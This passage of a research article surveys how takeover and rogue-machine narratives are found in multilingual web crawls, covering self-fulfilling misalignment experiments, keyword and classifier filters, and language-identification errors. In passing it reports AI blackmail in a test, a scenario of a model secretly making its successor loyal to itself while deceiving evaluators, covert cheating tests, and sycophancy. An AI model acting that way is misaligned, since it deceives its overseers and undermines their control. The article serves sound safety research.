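# Detecting AI-takeover and rogue-machine stories in multilingual web crawls

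## What counts as an AI-takeover narrative, and why look for one outside English?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. That text includes many novels, film summaries, fan fiction stories, forum arguments and newspaper columns about machines turning on people and, more recently, technical papers on how an AI system might deceive the people who run it. Some researchers suspect that training on such material makes a model more likely to behave in the way the material describes. To test or act on this suspicion, they first have to find the relevant text among billions of web pages. They have built tools to do this in English, but developers also train on web pages in many other languages, where it is much less clear how well the tools work.

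### What belongs in the class

An AI-takeover narrative is a text, fictional or not, in which AI systems or machines gain or seek power over people against their will. In the *Terminator* films, a familiar example, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. A non-fiction example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, in which a system called Agent-4 is assigned to build its own successor and sets out to make it loyal to Agent-4.

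In a rogue-machine narrative, a particular machine turns against its makers or users, whether or not it seeks wider power. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of the crew but does not seek power over the rest of humanity. Many stories, including Skynet's, fit both definitions.

AI-risk text is the wider class, which includes both kinds of narrative as well as safety research, news and argument about AI causing serious harm. A newspaper column arguing that a future AI system might resist being switched off is AI-risk text but not a narrative.

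Suppose a labour inspectorate reports that a robot arm in a car plant restarted while a technician was inside its safety cage clearing a jam, and crushed him against a conveyor. The local paper may well have run the headline "Robot kills worker", but the report belongs to none of the classes above. The arm was repeating a programmed movement, the cause was a faulty switch on the gate, and the robot didn't turn against anyone. If a columnist used the same accident to warn that autonomous machines will soon decide who lives, the column would be AI-risk text. A human reader can tell these cases apart in seconds, but their vocabulary is rather similar, which makes them harder to separate with software that relies on word choice.

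A web crawl is a large collection of pages that a program gathers by following links, and a multilingual crawl holds pages in many languages, sorted by language. Two public examples are mC4, from Google, and FineWeb2, from Hugging Face. A detector is any procedure that marks documents as AI-risk text, whether a list of words, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model told to judge each page.

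Recall is the share of documents in the class that the detector marks, and precision is the share of marked documents that belong to the class. If a crawl of one million pages contains 1,000 takeover narratives, and a detector marks 2,000 pages, 800 of them correctly, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. The 200 narratives it missed stay in the collection, and the 1,200 pages it marked wrongly are accident reports and reviews of robot vacuum cleaners. Someone cleaning a training set will worry mostly about the missed narratives, while someone counting narratives has to worry about both errors.

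### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people who build and use it. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI become more likely to misbehave; the name comes from a 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to continue any text, in any voice. The proposed explanation is that when the model is later prompted to act as an AI assistant, it predicts what an assistant would do based on what its training text contained about AIs. If the AIs in that text mostly lie to their overseers and resist shutdown, the model would be more likely to do the same.

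Anthropic, which makes Claude, holds a version of this view. Its researchers had seen Claude resort to blackmail in a test, and The Next Web (2026) quotes them as believing that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". They may be right, but the claim should be checked against a comparison model trained without that text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text. A shorter second stage, called midtraining, used 50 billion tokens, with longer and higher-quality documents. The models differed in the text about AI in their training data.

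The researchers trained the unfiltered model on web text as collected. For the filtered model, they used a keyword list to remove documents about AI, which flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and replaced them with repeats of remaining documents. The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% extra synthetic documents, which language models had written as research papers, news articles, film summaries and similar texts. In each synthetic document, an AI system faced a high-stakes choice. It took the misaligned option in one model's documents and the aligned option in the other's.

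The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. One scenario, which takes its cue from the Agent-4 passage in *AI 2027*, puts the model in charge of designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it faithful to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The researchers had drawn 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and wrote the synthetic documents to match these. The remaining 1,503 came from textbook chapters and had no matching documents, so they give some idea of whether an effect reaches beyond the scenarios in the added text. Each model picked the misaligned option at these rates:

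| Training text | Article-sourced questions | Textbook-sourced questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The test has two options and presents them in both orders, so a model that guessed at random would score 50%. The unfiltered model and the 51% in the third row are both close to chance. Good examples had the clearest effect. Adding a small amount of text with good examples reduced the misaligned choice from 45% to 9%, and the rate also fell on the textbook questions. Bad examples had much less effect, adding six points on questions that matched the documents and nothing on the others.

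The comparison with the filtered model is the most relevant to stories on the web, because it is the only one that concerns text that was on the web to begin with. Taking the AI text out lowered the misaligned rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter removed most text about AI, including friendly and neutral discussion, so the experiment can't show whether the missing takeover stories caused the drop. Removing so much may also have had side effects. On a personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy, and closer to chance. Tice and colleagues think it probably had a poor grasp of how an AI system ought to behave at all. Isolating the effect of the stories would mean removing them and leaving the rest of the AI text in place, which requires a detector with much better precision than a broad filter.

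There is also some doubt about whether stories affect models more than other kinds of text. Tice and colleagues tried midtraining on fiction, including out-of-copyright novels such as Huckleberry Finn, edited to add a steadfast AI companion. The fiction did much worse than the short documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest this may be because fiction spends most of its words on scenery and other characters, or because a 6.9-billion-parameter model is too small to draw the lesson. By contrast, Anthropic has since reported that fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, along with documents about the constitution that sets out Claude's intended character, improved Claude's alignment even on tests quite unlike the stories. Both results concern stories about well-behaved AIs, so it is not yet known how much a novel about a murderous AI affects a model compared with a blog post on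 the same theme.

### What further training leaves of the effect

After midtraining, companies post-train a model before releasing it, using example conversations and judgements of better and worse answers to teach it to behave as an assistant should. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When the prompt then asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model picked the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model with added alignment documents 9%, a gap of 25 points, down from 36 before post-training. The model with added misalignment documents picked the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered one, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. One possible explanation is that a model that has learned clearly what bad behaviour looks like is easier to train out of it. However, when the researchers added the misalignment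 documents only towards the end of base training, they did find increases in misalignment that survived post-training. Each condition had only one training run, so I would not rely heavily on any one of these reversals.

Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested the idea in conditions closer to production in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. They started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models, and made three versions of it. One trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens), one on the same number of misaligned documents, and one on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the documents' effects.

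On the two-option questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than before and all three scored far better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models. This order did not hold on tests less similar to the training documents. On five of seven chat tests, the versions trained with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned version did better on a blackmail scenario, while the misaligned version did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version that had skipped the step, so the benefit may have come from the topic of alignment rather than the moral of the stories. In agentic tests, where a model works through a task in many steps and could covertly cheat or break rules, the average scores did not differ significantly.

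This does not overturn the comparison between filtered and unfiltered models, because OpenAI filtered nothing. All three versions had already gone through ordinary pretraining, including whatever the web contains about rogue machines, and the experiment measured the effect of adding a supplement.

A later experiment suggests why such effects fade. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters on an invented job, dispatching trading ships. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter, then fine-tuned it (a short round of further training) on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive called for the same choice. When the two later called for different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples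 (2%) to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

If a few contrary examples can undo that much midtraining, ordinary safety training may well undo much of the effect of takeover stories. The same brittleness is less reassuring where post-training contains mistakes or does not cover a situation. The evidence therefore gives developers a reason to find out how much of this text their models train on, but it does not establish that the text makes a finished product dangerous.

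### Two reasons to look outside English

One reason to look outside English is that an English-only detector may miss takeover narratives in other languages. A developer who uses one to filter a multilingual model's training data will remove the English narratives but may leave the Japanese, Russian and Portuguese ones. The developer would then describe the training set as filtered, although the filter may have worked only on English. Whether the remaining narratives matter depends on how many there are and on whether training on text in one language changes a model's behaviour in another.

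The other reason to look outside English is to check whether another language could supply a control corpus, meaning training text that contains little about AI risk. Researchers use a control corpus to test whether AI-risk text causes misbehaviour, by training one model with the stories and one without and comparing the two. Filtering English text to make one also removes much other text, as described above. Web pages in a language whose speakers write little about AI risk might serve as a natural control instead, but only if a count confirms that they contain few of these narratives. The count is necessary because Hollywood films, translated news stories and plot summaries reach most countries.

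A mistake here could do real damage to the conclusion. Suppose the supposed control corpus is full of translated Skynet, and the model trained on it misbehaves as often as the English one. The researcher would conclude that the stories make no difference, when in fact both models had trained on them. (How clean a corpus must be to serve as a control is partly a statistical question, and depends on how well one can estimate small amounts.)

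A corpus with no rogue machines in it would still influence a model through how it portrays people. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on one of two sets of documents, which portrayed AI users as helpful people or as exploiters. In a game where players send each other money, the model trained on the exploiter documents sent 8 cents to a person with a record of giving little back, and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Its stated beliefs about users shifted even when the documents made up only 1% of the training tokens. Training on discussion of misaligned AI produced a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour. A corpus in another language will differ from an English one in how it portrays both people and machines, and comparing the two would pick up both differences.

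### From one language to another

Ideally, researchers would train a model on, say, Turkish stories of machine revolt and then test it in English. The closest published experiments each differ from this design in some way.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) trained small models from scratch on two invented languages, stating some facts in only one language and then asking for them in the other. Some models learned to answer perfectly across languages and others did not. One model transferred years but not cities, although it recalled both perfectly well in the original language. So a fact stated in one language can become available in another, but good performance within a language does not guarantee it.

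The most direct evidence on dispositions, meaning general tendencies in behaviour, comes from emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke, Sztyber-Betley and others (2026) describe models that, after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, usually still refused openly harmful requests but misbehaved across unrelated subjects. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tested whether this spreads between languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful data in English only, then tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, to varying degrees. The researchers also found what looks like a shared direction for misalignment in the network's internal activity, and misalignment was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped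 most with that direction.

Two cautions apply. First, the training data consisted of bad behaviour rather than stories about it. Second, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. When they controlled for response length, the rapid recovery that others had reported largely disappeared. Length is hard to hold constant across languages because a model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may produce several times as many tokens for a sentence in Yoruba as for the same sentence in English. This could account for some of the unevenness between languages.

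For a developer who has left foreign-language stories in a training set, transfer from other languages to English is also more relevant than the reverse. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on harmless text in other languages changes behaviour in English. They wrote 1,000 innocuous prompts and answers with the help of a language model, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They evaluated 357 models, counting repeats and variations, on 440 harmful requests in English and in the fine-tuning language.

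Fine-tuning in another language changed behaviour in English, but not in a consistent direction. Gemma-3-1B complied with more harmful English requests after fine-tuning in every language except Irish, and its compliance rate often doubled. The larger Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer harmful English requests after fine-tuning in another language, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The fine-tuning text was harmless, so the models can't have learned these changes from its content. The results show that non-English training can disturb English behaviour, which the argument requires, but they are far from showing that a disposition described in Portuguese would appear in English.

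Other work finds only a weak connection between languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared six released models in 38 languages, checking whether each model gave a higher probability to a reply that flattered the user's opinion or to one that declined to. Models favoured the flattering reply more often in languages nearly absent from instruction training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in well-resourced ones. The gap was 11.1 percentage points for the least affected model and 36.4 for the most affected. That fits the idea that good behaviour learned mostly in English does not fully transfer to other languages, but the evidence is indirect, because the models may simply understand Khmer less well. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers correlational evidence that harmful prompts in such languages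 connect only weakly to the internal patterns that go with safety in English. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) traced the transfer to a sparse set of pathways that languages share, which would explain why transfer occurs but is uneven.

If that picture is right, takeover stories in a language that shares much of its internal machinery with English are the most likely to affect English behaviour, so a developer with limited time should probably check those languages first. With a control corpus, however, the researcher can train and test in a single language. The stories' presence in the corpus is then enough to spoil the experiment, even if their effects don't transfer to other languages.

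## How do detectors built for English find AI-risk text?

The best-documented detector of AI-risk text is the keyword list that Tice and colleagues wrote to produce their filtered model. A program searches each document for 685 English terms and decides from the matches alone whether to remove it. Other detectors use trained models that can take context into account, but these need more computation, which matters a great deal for a collection of several hundred million pages.

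### The keyword list

The terms fall into nine categories:

| Category | Terms | Examples | What flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Any one term |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Any one term |
| AI laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Any one term |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Any one term |
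| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot, autonomous system | An entity term plus a negative or existential-risk term |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Only with an entity term |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Only with an entity term |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Only with an entity term |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Only with an entity term |

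GLaDOS is the murderous computer in the *Portal* video games. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of very capable AI. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common post-training method. A transformer is the type of neural network inside almost every large language model (LLM).

The program flags any document that mentions Skynet. A huge number of harmless pages contain the word "robot", so that word counts only when the page also contains a term such as "kills" or "extinction". This still catches many harmless pages. For example, the list would flag the accident report described earlier, in which a robot arm crushed a technician, because a page headed "Robot kills worker" contains both terms, even if it also mentions the faulty switch on the gate.

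The program ignores capitalization, so it matches both "Skynet" and "SKYNET", as a headline might print it. But it also treats the word "anthropic" in "anthropic principle", a cosmological idea about why the universe permits observers, as a match for the company Anthropic. "LLM" can also mean a master's degree in law, and "transformer" can mean equipment in an electricity substation. Any of these terms would flag a page immediately.

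The program also searches the whole document, so the two terms in a pair can be thousands of words apart. The 128 entity terms and the 336 terms that can complete a pair make 43,008 possible combinations, so a long document has many chances to contain one by accident. For example, "goals" is one of the 336 terms, and a report on a robot football tournament would almost certainly use it.

A detector this broad is unlikely to miss a takeover story in English. It might miss a short one if the narrator always calls the machine by a human name, such as Martha, and the machine's only violent act is to leave an airlock shut. A full-length novel would almost certainly contain a listed pair somewhere.

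The researchers deliberately accepted the false alarms because they wanted a model that had read very little about AI, and missed documents could spoil the experiment. Wrongly removing a document did little harm. After post-training, their filtered model averaged 0.48 across seven standard tests of ability, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model. They say the list is probably unsuitable for production training and suggest that later work use more precise methods.

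### What 100% recall means here

Tice and colleagues wrote the list by hand, adding terms that tend to appear in discussions of misaligned AI. To check it, they labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed AI systems or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They aimed to flag all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. They needed the limit because a list of very common words could also flag all 230. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

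Catching all 230 documents says little about how many the list would catch among pages its designers had never seen. Anyone who can look at the misses while writing a list can keep adding terms until there are none left. A fair test would set aside some labelled documents, finish the list without looking at them, and only then count how many it catches. (The result would still carry some statistical uncertainty, depending on how many documents the researchers had set aside.)

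The sources of the labelled documents also matter. Most documents were either pages containing science-fiction terms, taken from the English web collection DCLM, or texts from two sources close to AI safety: LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk happens, and a collection of safety literature assembled by the StampyAI project. If the researchers found their science-fiction pages by searching for well-known names, the sample would contain few stories without those names, which are the stories a keyword list is most likely to miss. The sources also offer little chance of finding a rogue-machine story from a Nigerian newspaper or an Indian film site, even one written in English.

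The *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms* collection on Hugging Face appears to include this labelled set or a version of it. Each entry has a true-or-false label showing whether the filter should remove it. One entry, from a design studio's journal about a data-centre project for the software company Oracle, mentions HAL 9000 as a past vision of the future. It is labelled "Unrelated", and the filter is supposed to keep it. The keyword list would remove it because the term "HAL 9000" alone is enough to flag a document.

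Another entry, also labelled "Unrelated", comes from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book about existential risk, which discusses AI at some length. The longest text in the set has about 44,800 characters, far less than a whole book, so the label may describe only an opening that says little about AI. But if a labeller wrongly marks a relevant document as unrelated, a detector can miss it and keep its perfect recall score.

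### What the list flagged

Most of the flagged documents contained both an entity term and a negative term, and the next largest group contained general AI terms. The most frequent triggers were technical phrases such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", along with pairs such as "agents" with "risk" and "MI" with "risk". "MI" presumably stands for machine intelligence, but it is also the medical abbreviation for myocardial infarction (heart attack), and an article about heart attacks is quite likely to mention risk. "Agents" may be estate agents or chemical agents. Overlaps like these might explain why biology and ecology were among the main subjects of the flagged documents, along with science, software and the military.

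Tice and colleagues print three of the flagged documents. One is a column about six types of AI that the columnist thinks ethical developers should avoid. The columnist calls AI perhaps the most powerful tool humans have and says it can diagnose cancer at a glance, then warns that AI applied to the wrong problem is "dangerous snake oil". The column meets the rule for a pair because "AI" is an entity term and "dangerous" is a negative adjective. The column might count as AI-risk text, depending on what the six types are, but in the printed passage the danger comes from people using AI where it does not work, and no machine turns on anyone or seeks power.

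The second document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free course on professional networking. After the advertisement, the guest says that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any other human-like species of equal intelligence. The researchers take this to mean war between humans and AIs. That may be right in the context of the interview, but the printed passage does not mention AI. The remaining example is a news report on a public meeting about how the US military should use AI, illustrated with a robot that searches for land mines.

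It was reasonable to remove all three for the original experiment, but they would be a problem for someone counting takeover narratives. If one page in 500 contained such a narrative, a list that caught every one while flagging 9.30% of all pages would have a precision of only about 2%. The true share is unknown, but this hypothetical example shows why the 9.30% figure can't be used to estimate how common these stories are.

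Kumar and colleagues drew the same distinction when they checked their documents about AI users for stray descriptions of conduct. A word matcher flagged 382 documents in one set and 243 in the other, out of 12,439 in each. They reported these figures as the matcher's flag rates and warned against reading them as the share of documents that really had the problem.

### Classifiers and prompted judges

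A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it may learn that "transformer" next to "voltage" doesn't refer to AI. A prompted judge is a language model that assesses each page using a written description of the class instead of labelled examples.

The most useful comparison of these methods comes from a search for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than AI risk. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran this search. Each classifier was measured with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is high only when both are high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole training corpus, so Anthropic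 used the small model to scan it.

They also tried fastText, a simple classifier that learns from words and two-word sequences and needs orders of magnitude less compute than the small language model. The method that needed the least compute was a list of names connected with weapons. Unlike the AI keyword list, it scored a document by how densely the names appeared, so one name in a long article would barely raise the score. A similar rule would probably not flag the design studio that mentioned HAL 9000 once, but it might also miss a long novel that names its rogue computer only a few times.

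A more unusual method compares two language models, one of which the researchers trained further on harmful documents. They then measured how well each model predicted a new document. If the further-trained model predicted it much better, the document probably resembled the harmful material. For takeover stories, this method would not require a list of fictional computers' names, but it might detect the style of science fiction as much as the plot.

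The F1 scores come from artificial test documents. Claude wrote the harmless ones as answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version trained without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones as answers to questions about weapons. Real web pages are much messier. Sonnet, given a prompt, had scored best on the artificial documents, but when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check after the small classifier, the filter did not reduce weapons knowledge. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pages differed too much from the test documents, and that labelled examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than instructions do.

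AI-takeover narratives are likely to pose the same difficulty. The prompt needs to specify how to classify a cinema listing for *The Terminator*, a joke about a toaster plotting revenge, and an essay arguing that machine revolt is impossible. A judge given broad instructions will flag documents broadly. Tice and colleagues used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to check flagged documents outside their main pipeline, and it also marked the podcast with the networking advertisement for removal.

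### A cheap list followed by a classifier

A developer can save money by running a keyword list over everything and sending only the matches to a classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a multi-stage filter to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They used it on DCLM, the English collection that was later filtered with the AI keyword list.

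They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract specialised terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics, then prompted it again to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A step like this might have removed "transformer" from the AI list. The 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of the terms went on to the next stage.

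The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small model made for tasks such as classification and trained on 198,184 documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that Llama had labelled. ModernBERT reads long documents in pieces, and the filter removed a document if any piece scored above a threshold. A takeover subplot in one chapter could therefore be enough to remove a whole novel, which would help recall but might also remove a lot of unrelated text.

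The keyword list alone had a recall of about 98% on the evaluation documents. Its precision was 58% on one set and 44% on another that included web pages the list had already flagged. Precision could be quite different on an ordinary crawl, because more than a third of the evaluation documents belonged to the unwanted class, a far higher share than on the web, and many of the others were biology papers, which are unusually easy to confuse with that class. Recall could also differ, because most of the documents in the unwanted class were papers or rewritten papers.

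The list flagged 9.36% of documents in the midtraining data, and the classifier returned nearly half of these to the training set, leaving 4.96% flagged. On tests of the unwanted biology, the model trained on unfiltered data averaged 39.7%, compared with 29.9% for the model filtered with the list alone and 30.5% for the model filtered with both stages. On general tests, the two filtered models scored 55.5% and 57.4%, respectively. Gaps of one or two points may be noise, but O'Brien and colleagues found no sign that the extra precision made the filter miss much more unwanted material.

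The whole filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About two thirds of this went to having language models write and label examples for the classifier. A developer could reuse the classifier on more English text without repeating this step.

Adapting this design to AI-risk text would be fairly straightforward in English. The existing keyword list could flag documents, and a classifier could then separate stories of machine revolt from substation manuals and pages about law degrees. But the classifier can only correct the list's false positives, because it does not check documents the list missed. If the list catches 98% of takeover narratives and the classifier recognises 90% of those, overall recall is about 88%. Even a perfect classifier would not help in a language where the list catches almost nothing.

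### What other researchers can use

Tice and colleagues wrote that their open-source repository would include the complete term lists, but no public copy had turned up by October 2026. Anyone who wants to reproduce the lists exactly, or translate them, has only the categories, their sizes and a few example terms from each.

The researchers have released their filtered training data, however, and the original DCLM collection is also public. Someone could in principle compare the two to find which documents the list removed. They could then read a random sample of those documents to estimate the list's precision for takeover narratives, which the paper does not report. Reading a sample of the remaining documents would give some idea of what the list missed, though the sample would have to be large, since missed stories are presumably rare.

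The closest newer filter targets a related subject: text about how an AI could subvert human control and how people could defend against this. In a research note from October 2026, O'Brien, Spencer Kitts, Cameron Tice and Alek Westover report training models with and without this text. The models trained without it showed much less knowledge of subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. There is good reason for such a filter to remove a technical paper on evading monitors, but much less reason for it to remove a film summary in which the robots win.

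## What do multilingual web crawls contain, and how much of it is translated from English?

Tice and colleagues ran their keyword list over a collection of English pages. A similar search in Turkish or Japanese would start from a multilingual crawl, whose pages have been sorted by language with software. Some pages will be in the wrong language group, and for some languages many will be. Translation adds another problem, because a detector that finds a takeover story in thirty languages may have found thirty versions of one English article.

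### From web page to training text

Most multilingual crawls begin with Common Crawl, a project that regularly publishes free snapshots of part of the web. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed 96 of these snapshots. They dropped pages whose addresses appeared on a blocklist of adult sites, then extracted the readable text from each page's code. An earlier project, FineWeb, had already taken the English pages, about 40% of the total, so they worked on the other 60%.

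They sorted these pages by language with GlotLID, a small classifier that works from short sequences of characters and gives each document a language and a confidence score. They kept a document only if its score passed a threshold, set for each language at one standard deviation below the median score but always between 0.3 and 0.9. In their tests, Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8. Swahili did best at around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the documents. mC4 had used a threshold of 0.7 for every language.

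The next step, deduplication, removes near copies. Penedo and colleagues looked for documents that shared many five-word sequences and kept one from each cluster. They did this separately for each language, which is sensible for cleaning but does not remove translations. The French and Spanish versions of an article both stay in because the program never compares them, and they would share almost no five-word sequences if it did.

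Filtering then removes pages that look like junk, such as those with repeated text or without the common words of their language. These rules can treat languages unequally. For example, mC4 kept only pages with at least three lines of 200 or more characters. Two hundred characters is a couple of sentences in English but a long paragraph in Chinese, so a Chinese short story made up of short lines of dialogue could fail the test when its English translation would pass.

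Penedo and colleagues included each document one to ten times in training, depending on how many copies were in its cluster and how often their filters rejected clusters of that size. A plot summary that a moderate number of sites had copied might therefore appear once in the published collection and ten times in a training run, so counting stories in the collection doesn't show exactly how many copies a model trains on.

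### Three crawls and their dates

Google built mC4 to train a multilingual model, and *mT5* (2020) describes both the model and the data. HPLT 3.0 comes from a European academic consortium. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes it as probably the largest multilingual collection that anyone can download.

| | mC4 | FineWeb2 | HPLT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 101 | 1,868 pairs of language and script | Nearly 200 pairs of language and script |
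| Size | 8.5 billion sentences | 5 billion documents | 29 billion documents |
| English | Included | Left to FineWeb | Included, over half the tokens |
| Source | 71 Common Crawl snapshots | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | 57 Common Crawl snapshots, plus Internet Archive crawls |
| Dates | Up to 2020 | Summer 2013 to April 2024 | 2012 to 2025 |
| Language identification | CLD3 | GlotLID | OpenLID-v2 |

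Arabic in Arabic letters and Arabic in Latin letters, for example, count as two language-script pairs. The size of mC4 comes from a later audit that counted sentences, so it can't be compared directly with the sizes of HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb2. Oepen and colleagues measured those two in the same units and found 13 trillion non-English tokens in HPLT 3.0, their own collection, and 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2.

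The crawl dates matter because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. mC4 stops about two years before that, so a Portuguese page in it about dangerous AI is likely to discuss a film, a novel or a famous scientist's warning. FineWeb2 runs for 17 months after the release and HPLT 3.0 for longer, so both include news coverage of chatbots, arguments about whether AI might escape human control, and some text that chatbots wrote. *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, so FineWeb2 can't contain it in any language.

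Comparing Turkish pages from mC4 with English pages from HPLT 3.0 would therefore mean comparing two periods as well as two languages. Even within one collection, text can be older than the snapshot that contains it. A crawler that visits a film site in 2024 will collect reviews from 2005, so later crawls also contain older material. HPLT 3.0 is weighted more towards earlier years than its end date suggests, because the Internet Archive crawls it uses stop in 2020.

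### Pages filed under the wrong language

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), the source of the sentence count for mC4, is the best-known check on crawls of this kind. Fifty-one volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from 205 language files in five collections. They marked each line as acceptable, in the wrong language, or not language at all (such as a product code or a row of broken symbols). They found nothing usable in 15 of the files, and less than half was usable in 87. The figures are rough because some volunteers were working with dictionaries in languages they didn't speak.

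An audit of mC4 checked 48 languages. On average, 16% of the lines in a language's file were in another language and 11% were not language at all. Weighting the languages by size lowers these figures to 2% and 5%. Few people had noticed the problem because English, Russian, Spanish and five other large languages make up over 63% of mC4 and are nearly clean, so a developer who samples pages at random sees little wrong.

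In four of the 48 files, over half the text was in another language. Much of the Shona file was in Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian file was in Twi, a language of Ghana. When the identification tool has no label for a page's language, it files the page under the most similar language it knows. A researcher who searched the Shona file with a good list of Shona keywords could therefore find no takeover stories because much of the text is in Kinyarwanda. The researcher might then mistake this for evidence that Shona speakers rarely write such stories and that Shona is a promising control corpus.

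Later tools have reduced this problem. GlotLID has about 1,880 labels, including some for noise, compared with 107 for CLD3. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested both and six other tools on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers, and on cleaner test sets. On the pooled test data for the 76 languages that seven of the tools all cover, GlotLID had an F1 score of 0.92, OpenLID-v2 of 0.79 and CLD3 of 0.62.

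GlotLID does worse on web text, averaging 0.69 on the volunteers' web lines, compared with 0.97 on professionally translated sentences across the languages it covers. Its true score on web text could be even lower. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used GlotLID and similar tools to find most of the pages for the volunteers to label, so the test mostly left out pages that none of the tools recognised.

Even a very accurate language identification tool does badly with rare languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GlotLID wrongly assigned about 0.006% of other text to a given language, averaged over 1,351 languages. At that rate, 300,000 pages in a crawl of 5 billion would be wrongly labeled as that language. If the web had only 10,000 genuine pages in the language, about 97% of the pages with its label would be in something else.

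Penedo and colleagues report that pages in the wrong language sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's file when it had a large close relative. To fix this, they listed words that are common in each language and rare in others, then measured the share of documents in each file that contained none of the listed words. The share was above 10% in roughly a third of about 1,900 languages. In those files, they removed the documents without a listed word unless the web address suggested that the page was in the right language. People checked three of the smaller languages by hand and found that precision had improved by almost 30% in some cases.

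Closely related languages are still often mislabeled. For HPLT 3.0, fluent speakers read an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages. In 18 of these languages, at most about 4% of documents were in the wrong language, allowing for sampling error. For Asturian, between 19% and 31% were in the wrong language, often Spanish. For Bosnian, it was between 66% and 75%, mostly Serbian. A Bosnian keyword list would probably work reasonably well on Serbian text because the two are so similar, but most of the takeover stories counted as Bosnian would be Serbian.

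### Leftover English and very small files

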